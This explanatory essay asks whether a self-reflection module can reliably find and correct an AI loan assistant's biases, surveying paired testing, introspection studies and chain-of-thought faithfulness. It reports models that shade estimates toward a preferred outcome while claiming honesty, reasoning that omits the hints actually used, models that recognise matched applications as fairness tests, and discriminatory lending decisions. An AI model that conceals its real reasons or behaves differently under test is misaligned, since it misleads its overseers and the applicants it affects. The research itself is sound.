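# Self-reflection in AI systems: whether a model that learns from its own interactions can find and correct its own biases

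## What a reflection module does and what would count as success

Self-reflection in AI is a procedure in which a system reviews its earlier outputs and uses the review to change its later behaviour. A reflection module does this by evaluating a model's conversations or decisions and applying the results through written notes or further training. Developers have mostly built such modules to improve performance on tasks like programming. A more ambitious proposal is to use them to correct bias. For example, a lender that screens loan applications with a language model would want the model to detect and correct any unjustified differences in how it treats applicants.

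A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Agentic Large Language Models* as, in principle, a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software around the model, which they call the harness, copies the earlier exchanges into every new prompt.

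What a model learns from its interactions can be kept in one of three places. The easiest to use is the current conversation. If a loan officer types that a file contains a mistake, the correction stays in the prompt and influences later answers until the conversation ends. The second is a store outside the model, where the harness saves text so that it can paste relevant pieces into later prompts. An agent (a model that a harness lets act over many steps) can fill this store with its own notes on past tasks, and the store is then called an experience memory. The weights stay the same, and behaviour changes because the input changes. The third place is the weights, which developers change by training the model further on records of its interactions. This affects every later user. Van Duijn and colleagues consider that, for most applications, such training is too slow to run while a user waits.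 Changes to the weights are also the hardest to inspect, because they are spread over billions of numbers and have no readable form, whereas anyone can read a stored note and delete it.

### The loop at a loan desk

An assistant that screens mortgage applications, for example, receives the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income), the loan as a share of the house's value, and a few facts about the neighbourhood. It writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought, and then approves or denies the application, with reasons.

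The example is close to real practice. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had denied. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other put the same applicant in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications with the original neighbourhood and 34.0% of those with the mostly white one. All four models are small and far below the best systems of 2026, so the size of the gap may not carry over to frontier models.

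Now attach a reflection module to the assistant. Its work is a loop of five steps:

1. Notice. The module goes through a month of decisions and flags that denials run high in neighbourhoods with large minority populations.
2. Explain. It looks for the cause, perhaps by asking the model, and arrives at something like "the assistant reads the neighbourhood as a sign of weak collateral".
3. Revise. It reopens the affected files and decides them again without that consideration.
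4. Store. It writes a lesson into the experience memory, or adds the corrected files to a training set.
5. Reuse. When the next application comes in, the harness retrieves the lesson, or the retrained model runs, and the decision comes out differently.

The loop goes back to two methods from 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafts an answer, comments on the draft and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent stores a short reflection after a failed attempt and reads it before the next one, while its weights stay unchanged. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose "Self-Reflection module" writes a new plan into a small memory whenever an action scores zero.

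Noticing a bias is harder than noticing the failures these systems dealt with. In the household simulations that Shinn and colleagues used, a crude rule could flag a problem when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or had taken more than thirty actions. There is no comparable signal when a loan assistant wrongly denies an application, because the decision looks finished and the applicant goes away.

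The later steps can fail too. A wrong explanation, once stored, affects every later application, and even a correct lesson may not change the model's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their test with anti-bias instructions added to the prompt, one of which explicitly said that neighbourhood composition must not influence the decision or the reasons. That instruction is about as good a lesson as a reflection module could write. The instructions did not consistently narrow the gaps, and under some conditions the gaps grew.

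### Two senses of bias, and why one file never shows it

People use "bias" both for a measurable tendency and for an injustice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the first sense: a bias is a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by a feature of the input. Whether the shift is unfair depends on the task. A high debt-to-income ratio shifts loan decisions, as it should. In the paper's hiring experiments, one model, QwQ-32B, chose to interview candidates 4 percentage points more often when the application showed stronger Spanish. That looks sensible for a receptionist at a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients but arbitrary for a job where nobody speaks Spanish, even though the measurement is the same. A lender, a regulator or a court has to say which features are off limits. The module can work from such a list but cannot derive it from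 the decisions.

A bias is also different from a mistake. Suppose the assistant misreads a debt-to-income ratio of 34% as 43% and denies the loan. This is a one-off error that a second reading can find, because the evidence for it is in the file.

An unverbalized bias shifts a model's decisions but rarely turns up as a reason in its chain of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues found one in Claude Sonnet 4 using synthetic loan applications. In one case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed the decision. The model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version, but in the other it accepted the same ratio given the applicant's creditworthiness. It mentioned religion in neither. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of roughly 90 approvals. Where the decision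 flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a consideration.

A careful reviewer who read either response alone would probably let it pass, because the ratio was borderline and a competent officer could have gone either way. Reading more carefully would not help, because the bias is a difference between decisions, averaged over many applications. Let M(x) be 1 if the model approves application x and 0 if it denies it, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the same application with and without the feature. The bias is the average of M(x⁺) − M(x⁻). A single response gives only one of these two terms, for one applicant. Even both terms for one applicant would prove little, since irrelevant changes of wording can also flip a borderline decision. Over many applications, accidental flips tend to cancel, while a bias pushes more decisions one way than the other.

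A month of logged decisions is not enough to show whether the assistant is biased. The log holds thousands of decisions, but not the ones the assistant would have made if the same applicants had lived in other neighbourhoods. Applicants from different neighbourhoods also differ in income and debt, so the high denial rate that the module flagged could come from the assistant's bias or from ordinary differences in finances. To tell which, somebody has to run a paired test, which means giving the model two inputs that differ in only one feature and comparing the decisions. Otherwise, the module would need some way to identify the tendency without measuring it.

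### What "reliably" has to mean

It is easy to build a module that reports finding and fixing biases, but one that reliably finds and fixes them would meet four requirements, each measured by a number.

The module should find most of the real biases, measured as the share it flags of all the features that demonstrably shift the assistant's decisions. The count has to cover more than approvals, because a module that checked only approval rates would have missed the bias in Mistral-7B, one of the models that Agarwal and colleagues audited. Mistral-7B denied the two versions of an application at nearly the same rate. But when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. Each extra reason is one more thing for the applicant to fix before reapplying.

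A reflection module should also raise few false alarms, which is hard because most features of an application don't cause a bias. For example, a module might check 100 features, 10 of which do. If it catches 8 of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90, it raises 17 flags, and 9 of them are wrong. If the assistant then learns to disregard a feature it had been using properly, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, its lending decisions get worse.

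Next, the correction should do no new damage. An assistant that denies everybody would show no bias, so a measured shift of zero counts as success only if the decisions on ordinary files are still good. The correction can also harm another group. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small models descriptions of people built from attributes such as race, height and sexual orientation, then told the models to review their judgement for stereotypes. They measured how much the pleasantness associated with the word "person" inside the networks varied between descriptions. Reflection cut that variation by between 73% and 88%, depending on the model, but sometimes made matters worse for particular groups. After reflection, Llama-3-8B moved to the neutral answer ("it cannot be evaluated") for 86.5%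 of the descriptions that included "heterosexual", against 48.1% of those that included "homosexual". The descriptions are artificial and pleasantness is a rough stand-in for prejudice, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in loan decisions, but it does show why an average over all groups is the wrong score.

Finally, the correction has to last. In the household experiments of Shinn and colleagues, the agent kept only its three most recent reflections. A memory of that size would lose a lesson about neighbourhoods as soon as three newer lessons arrived. A module that keeps learning can also drift, meaning that its behaviour changes gradually and lastingly in a direction nobody chose. Repeating the same tests after a thousand more applications would help reveal either problem.

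These numbers must all be based on evidence about the model's behaviour that does not come from the module's own verdicts. Otherwise, a module that finds nothing could get a perfect score.

### The human precedent

Psychologists found a version of this problem in people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". The effect could be detected only by counting choices across many shoppers.

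Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice do not look back at the process that produced it. They consult a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, and they are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. The studies do not show how often people go wrong, since the researchers picked many of the situations because they expected errors. The researchers also admit that their own guesses about which factors would have an effect were no better than their subjects' reports. They found the actual effects by comparing how people behaved under different conditions.

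*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) added a second difficulty, that people who know about a bias still exempt themselves from it. In the study, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and had to say how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said it would rate them less favourably. Another 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest, and although any one of these students could have been right, it is unlikely that all of them were.

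In a separate survey, however, students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastinate or to underestimate how long a job will take. Pronin and colleagues attributed this to awareness, since people eventually notice when they miss a deadline. A loan assistant seldom gets that kind of feedback on a wrongful denial, because an applicant who is denied a loan has no chance to repay it.

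These studies leave open whether a language model is in the shoppers' position. When it explains a decision, it might be using information about what produced the decision that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs would lack. Or it might be offering a plausible theory of what sways loan officers, assembled from its training text. It is also unclear whether a reflection module that can recognise a bias in another model's files would recognise the same bias in its own.

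## Measuring the bias from outside first

Nobody can tell from a model's explanation alone whether it rests on inside knowledge or on a plausible theory. Suppose the loan assistant reports that an applicant's religion plays no part in its decisions. The report is false if changing the religion changes the decisions, but its wording doesn't reveal whether that happens. Asking about more features doesn't solve the problem. If 3 of 20 features bias the assistant, a module that reports no bias for any of the 20 is right about 17 of them, even with no information about the model. To score a self-report, somebody first has to find out which features affect the decisions, using a method that doesn't rely on what the model reports about itself.

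In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) measured bias from outside by asking models questions such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. They added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause and one on the other side to a bad cause. In one run, the good cause won if the estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 first arrived at 54 million, then kept lowering its figure for spots per giraffe until the total reached 36 million, while repeatedly asserting that its answer was honest.

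An estimate of 36 million is defensible on its own. The bias appears only when the researchers sample many answers to this prompt and to a version with the donation rule reversed, and find that the two sets of estimates differ. Qwen models were also biased, but they often wrote openly that they were aiming to benefit the good cause. The measurement therefore supports the Qwen models' account of themselves, while the same test contradicts another model's account.

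### The paired test

To measure bias in a yes-or-no decision, an evaluator can take 1,000 loan applications and write two versions of each, A and B, that differ only in one feature, such as religious affiliation. The evaluator then runs the assistant on all 2,000 texts and compares the decisions within each pair. Version B can also leave the affiliation out, in which case the model that reads it is a blinded copy.

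In most pairs, the assistant will approve both versions or neither. Suppose it approves only version A in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only version B in 30. The shift is then (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of A.

Could this be luck? Borderline applications can flip even when the feature has no effect. But in that case a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, and the 90 flips are like 90 tosses of a fair coin. Such tosses give 45 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so 60 heads is roughly 3.2 standard deviations too many. McNemar's test squares this number. If b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction, the statistic is

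(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

If there were no real effect, a value of 10 or more would occur with a probability of about 0.0016 (the p-value). The formula ignores pairs that agree, but it still counts flips that cancel each other. With 310 flips one way and 280 the other, the shift would still be 3 points, but the statistic would be only about 1.5 and p about 0.22, which is not evidence of a real effect.

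A reflection module that tests many features is likely to raise false alarms. If it tests 20 harmless features and flags everything with p below 0.05, it has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 0.05 by the number of features. The religion result passes the threshold for 20 features (0.0025) but fails the one for 50 (0.001). Each added feature makes a real bias harder to confirm, unless the module also runs more pairs.

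Both versions should come from the same application. In a side experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded the instructions, and applicants with Black-associated names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the two groups of names were on different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

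### Letting another model propose the features

The paired test needs a feature to test, and a lender's own list would probably include only those the law names. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore had a model draw up the list. They sorted the inputs for each task into ten clusters of similar texts, took three from each, and asked OpenAI's o3 what in these 30 texts might sway a biased human. o3 saw the inputs but not the decisions of the model under test. For each feature, it also wrote one instruction for strengthening it and one for weakening or removing it. GPT-4.1-mini used these instructions to write the pairs, and GPT-5.2 discarded features whose two versions differed in other relevant ways.

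The next step separates unverbalized biases from the rest. GPT-5-mini checks whether the chains of thought cite the feature as a reason. If more than 30% of the ordinary responses cite it, the pipeline drops the feature. It later repeats the check, with the same limit, on the pairs where the decision flipped. Restating the applicant's religion doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does. The exact limit doesn't matter much, because models tend to cite a feature either very rarely or most of the time. The remaining features have to pass McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction.

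The researchers applied this method to seven models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, and Gemma 3 in two sizes, 12B and 27B) and three tasks. The hiring task had 1,336 inputs, the loan task 2,500 and university admissions 1,500. The bias sizes below are in percentage points, and the ranges cover different models and different ways of signalling the same feature.

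| Task | Whom the bias favours | Models affected | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | applicants with Black-associated names or affiliations | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | applicants writing correct English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
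| Loans | applicants writing formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender bias favoured women and every racial bias favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite direction of bias with minority neighbourhoods. The two studies used different models and different cues, so a lender can't infer from either result which way its own assistant is biased.

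The religion row is the Claude Sonnet 4 case described earlier, and it shows how much pairing helps. McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gives p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers' 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points barely excludes zero because they computed it with a method for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing.

The same model had a larger bias on ethnicity, with a shift of 6 points over all pairs. In one pair, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a motorcycle loan. The model rejected the version that listed him as Caucasian, describing the income as suspiciously high for a janitor and raising possible fraud. It approved the version that listed him as African American, describing the same income as strong. The model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the flipped responses.

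The researchers found biases involving Spanish fluency, correct English and formal writing, which earlier manual studies of these decisions had not covered. In one pair, Gemma 3 27B rejected a well-off applicant who wrote casually about borrowing for a nice vacation, but approved the same request in formal prose. To investigate the Spanish result, the researchers tested other languages on four models, with 200 pairs each. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This pattern points to ethnic association more than to a general preference for applicants who speak other languages, although none of these effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

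A list of unverbalized biases leaves out those the model openly cites, which may be the largest. Correct English shifted hiring decisions by 21.5 points, far more than it shifted loan decisions, but the pipeline dropped it from the hiring results because 79% of the responses cited it. A reflection module has to keep such features on its list, since a lender may object to them as much as to unverbalized ones.

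A model can also stay off the list by mentioning a feature often, even if only to dismiss it, because the filter counts a dismissal as a mention. Grok brought up race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions responses, against 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to underwriting. A model that routinely disclaims a feature this way could still be biased by it.

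To test how many real biases the pipeline catches, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular features and hide this from its reasoning. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 planted biases. It missed the other six because the mention detector mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a reference to the feature. But the planted instructions were blunt ("always approve when..."), and natural biases are weaker. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and the strict thresholds, the test reliably catches only shifts of about 4 to 5 points or more, while the biases it found averaged 3.4. Five repeat runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice. Failing to find a bias in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the feature has no effect.

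### Models that pass the direct question

Asking the model about prejudice would be easier, but its answers can mislead, as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed. GPT-4 did very well on existing benchmarks. When a question invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. On 70 yes-or-no decisions that stated the person's race, it said yes in 90.8% of cases for Black people and 89.2% for white people, according to the paper's supplement.

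A word association test measures bias indirectly. The model gets a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. The score is the share of words labeled "girl" that fit the stereotype, plus the share of words labeled "boy" that fit it, minus 1. Zero means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one run on school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" to seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" to seven, five of them in science and mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. With "black" and "white" as labels, it assigned all eight pleasant words to white and all eight unpleasant ones to black, for a score of 1.

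In a second test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then decided which should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. It tended to choose the white candidate for the executive post. Across eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared in the word associations and 19 of 21 in the decisions, though the decision biases were weaker. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) treats direct questioning as a form of self-reflection and likewise reports that models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B show little stereotyping when asked directly but a good deal when tested indirectly.

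It is less clear how much this matters for a loan desk. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues gave it one profile and a yes-or-no question, which is closer to how a loan assistant works. They also found that GPT-4 tended to make more discriminatory choices when its association score was higher, but it did both tasks in the same prompt, and they had designed the choices to match the words in the association task. They acknowledge that this limits how well the link applies to real decisions.

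They also asked GPT-4 to moderate its own biased answers, and it flagged almost none. But the moderation categories covered things like harassment, self-harm and violence, not stereotyping, so this was not a direct test of a reflection module. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), a prompt to reconsider was enough for ChatGPT to point out the bias in its word associations. That task makes self-review unusually easy because a single answer contains the whole pattern. Anyone who sees eight unpleasant words next to "black" can spot the problem, whereas a bias in loan decisions is spread over thousands of files.

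*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18, but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's (0.52 to 0.49) and left Llama 3.3's at 0.46. An audit therefore has to run the model with the same settings the lender uses.

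The largest recent test of bias based on names found almost none. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with hiring, lending and medical cases that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated single cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted one of 0.50 rank positions in the medical data and recovered 0.48. They recovered small planted biases less reliably, so small real ones remain possible. List order mattered at least as much as any name, with candidates in first place gaining 0.11 positions.

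### What a clean result can miss

Finding no bias in a test that varies names does not rule out racial bias in the assistant. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a Black- or white-associated name. They found no difference in approvals in the open models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had the widest neighbourhood gap in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The two studies differ in other ways (one used synthetic applications, the other real ones that lenders had denied), but the most likely lesson is that names and neighbourhoods are separate features and need separate tests.

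The paired test can only detect bias from features that someone thought to test. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) partly address this limitation in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They take more than 27,000 pairs of responses, along with the verdicts of three models that judged them, and search the texts for recurring features that predict the verdicts. The search doesn't need a list of suspected features. But a feature that predicts a verdict need not cause it, so any feature the search finds still has to go through a paired test.

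Writing the pairs is hard. In the work of Arcuschin and colleagues, the quality check rejected 235 of 556 proposed features (42%), including 167 of 257 in hiring. To make an applicant look younger, the editing model cut the work history to three years, which also removed most of the experience. To test the prestige of a school, it replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with an associate degree from a community college. Any shift in the decisions could then come from the change in experience or type of degree rather than age or prestige. Loan files are easier to edit because income or debt is a single number, and there the check rejected only 39 of 191 features. When one of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand on a five-point scale, 80% of the scores were within one point of the checking model's, so some bad pairs probably got through.

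The problem with carefully matched pairs is that they look like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models declared a tie every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. They also declared ties when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence for or against a hidden preference. The researchers had to mix the names across applications of different quality to get a usable ranking.

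Finally, an average of zero can hide biases that cancel out. Suppose an assistant flips 45 decisions in favour of women and 45 against them, so that McNemar's statistic is zero. If 40 flips favour women and 5 go against them on home-purchase loans, and the counts are reversed on business loans, each group gives a statistic of about 27, which is strong evidence of bias. Such cancellation may explain a result in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which lists bias for and against each gender separately. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures for women were 21.2 and 21.3, for a net of −0.1. Random flips could produce the same balance. Running identical applications twice would show how many flips to expect from chance, but someone would still have to guess which split to examine.

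The applicant, meanwhile, wants to know about one decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that measures how far the protected attributes moved each candidate's score and flags the decisions they changed. A two-point shift can change the outcome for a candidate one point above the cut-off, but not for one twenty points above it. A loan assistant that only writes "approve" or "deny" gives no score, so an auditor would have to run both versions of the file many times and compare their approval rates.

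## Asking the model what drove its decisions

Asking the assistant whether religion affected a loan decision takes a single prompt, far less work than a paired test. A reflection module would use such prompts to look for the cause of a bias. Researchers have compared models' self-reports with separately measured behaviour in several ways, and found that the reports range from fairly accurate to no better than chance.

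### Preferences that researchers trained in

The best results come from experiments in which researchers first gave the model a preference and then asked about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score

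w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled so that the attributes are comparable. A negative weight on ceiling height made Macbeth prefer low ceilings. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

To find the weights the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new either-or choices per character, each in a fresh conversation. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate the weights that best predicted those choices. GPT-4o's learned weights correlated with the planted ones at r = .84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In other fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. GPT-4o's reports correlated with its learned weights at .54, and GPT-4o-mini's at .50.

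The models could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because the conversations contained none of those choices. Common sense would not have helped either, since random weights favour low ceilings as often as high ones. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to the original GPT-4o, which had not learned the preferences. Its reports correlated with the trained model's weights at only .10.

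Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on accurate reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini, close to the best result they knew of for people (about .80). The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. On 100 characters that had not appeared in the training, GPT-4o's correlation rose from .46 to .71.

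The result for native preferences is the most relevant to a loan assistant, whose biases nobody planted, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The weights were no longer random, so common sense could account for part of the match between the weights the model reported and the ones it used. A model might choose cheap cereal for Jean Valjean and report a heavy weight on price because anyone would expect a poor man to care about price.

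Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences with any accuracy. The reports of two smaller models were negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers could not explain. A better-tuned version of the largest model acted on the planted preferences early in training but did not report them accurately until late in training. At the early stage, its choices matched the planted preferences at .82, but its reports matched its choices at only .25. Later the figures were .92 and .83.

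Models can also name broader tendencies. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), an earlier paper led by Jan Betley, researchers trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices and then asked them to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. Plunkett and colleagues caution that the training that made the models risk-seeking may also have taught them to describe themselves that way. They have the same concern about their own experiment. Training that makes Macbeth prefer low ceilings may also store the fact that he prefers them, which the model could then recall like any other fact about Macbeth.

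### Predicting its own answers

A different test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as whether it would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. At first they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

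The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, even though GPT-4o was more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions changed to match, which makes it less likely that the model was repeating a stored description.

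This is some evidence that a model has privileged access to what it will answer, but not evidence that it has access to why. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a model could work out its answer internally and read off the second character. Similarly, a loan assistant could predict that it would deny an application without having any information about whether religion affected the decision. Binder and colleagues also found that models struggled to predict themselves on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. A loan decision that follows a page of reasoning may be more like writing a story than completing a number sequence.

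Even the advantage over an outsider is open to dispute, because differences between two models can make one a poor judge of the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing models with near-twins, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in grammar. For each pair, they computed which sentence the model assigned the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched its near-twin's. They found no such advantage. These models, like an ordinary loan assistant, had no special training in self-prediction, so the result does not contradict that of Binder and colleagues.

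### What the chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought can leave out what drove a model's answer, even though the model writes it before answering rather than afterward. In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, the models followed the pattern on new questions but generally justified their answers with other reasons.

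*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to think at length. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so an explanation's length doesn't show that it is complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

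Young repeated the test on 12 open models. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to a wrong answer suggested by a written hint, and in 69.7% of them it acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, so no single percentage describes how reliably a model discloses what influenced it. Young suggests that the score rose because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

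The share of hints that models are found to acknowledge depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. For hints that gave a Stanford professor's opinion, a method that relied first on keywords, such as "the professor believes", put the share at 97.3%. A judge model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion put it at 53.9%.

Models most often acknowledged hints that looked like cheating. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that they had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The lower rate is a bad sign for a reflection module, which regularly shows a model its own earlier decisions. If the model repeats a decision to stay consistent, its reasoning will often cite something else.

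Which text the module keeps also matters. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A module that stores only the assistant's letters to applicants, not the reasoning, would lose most of these mentions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counters that reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it. In one example, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which helps it reach the hinted answer. The chain of thought is therefore more informative than the acknowledgement rates suggest, but a reader needs to compare it with the version without the hint to see what changed. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning reflected an applicant's religion in the same way when the model judged the same debt-to-income ratio differently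 after the religion changed.

### Which change would flip the decision

A lender could instead ask the assistant what would have to be different for it to approve the application. The answer is a counterfactual explanation, and the lender can test it by making the change and running the application again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way, on tasks small enough to run every possible input. In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 possible inputs. After each prediction, the model proposed a change meant to reverse it.

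On average, 97% of the proposed changes reversed the prediction, but most were much larger than necessary. In a similar task on house prices, o3 had to say what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. That answer is safe but reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's prediction changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, mostly because the changes were too small. No model found the smallest sufficient change more than 32% of the time on any task.

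Neither weak arithmetic nor random variation explains this. o3 always identified the closest of four alternatives when the researchers tested that separately. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording. In the 30 chains of thought they read from a DeepSeek-R1 model, it never explicitly tried to predict its own response, and it often wrote about the decision as if another model were making it. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

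This is a practical problem for a lender as well as a gap in the audit. If the assistant writes that it would have approved the loan at a debt-to-income ratio of 38%, the applicant might spend a year paying down debt to reach that figure and be denied again.

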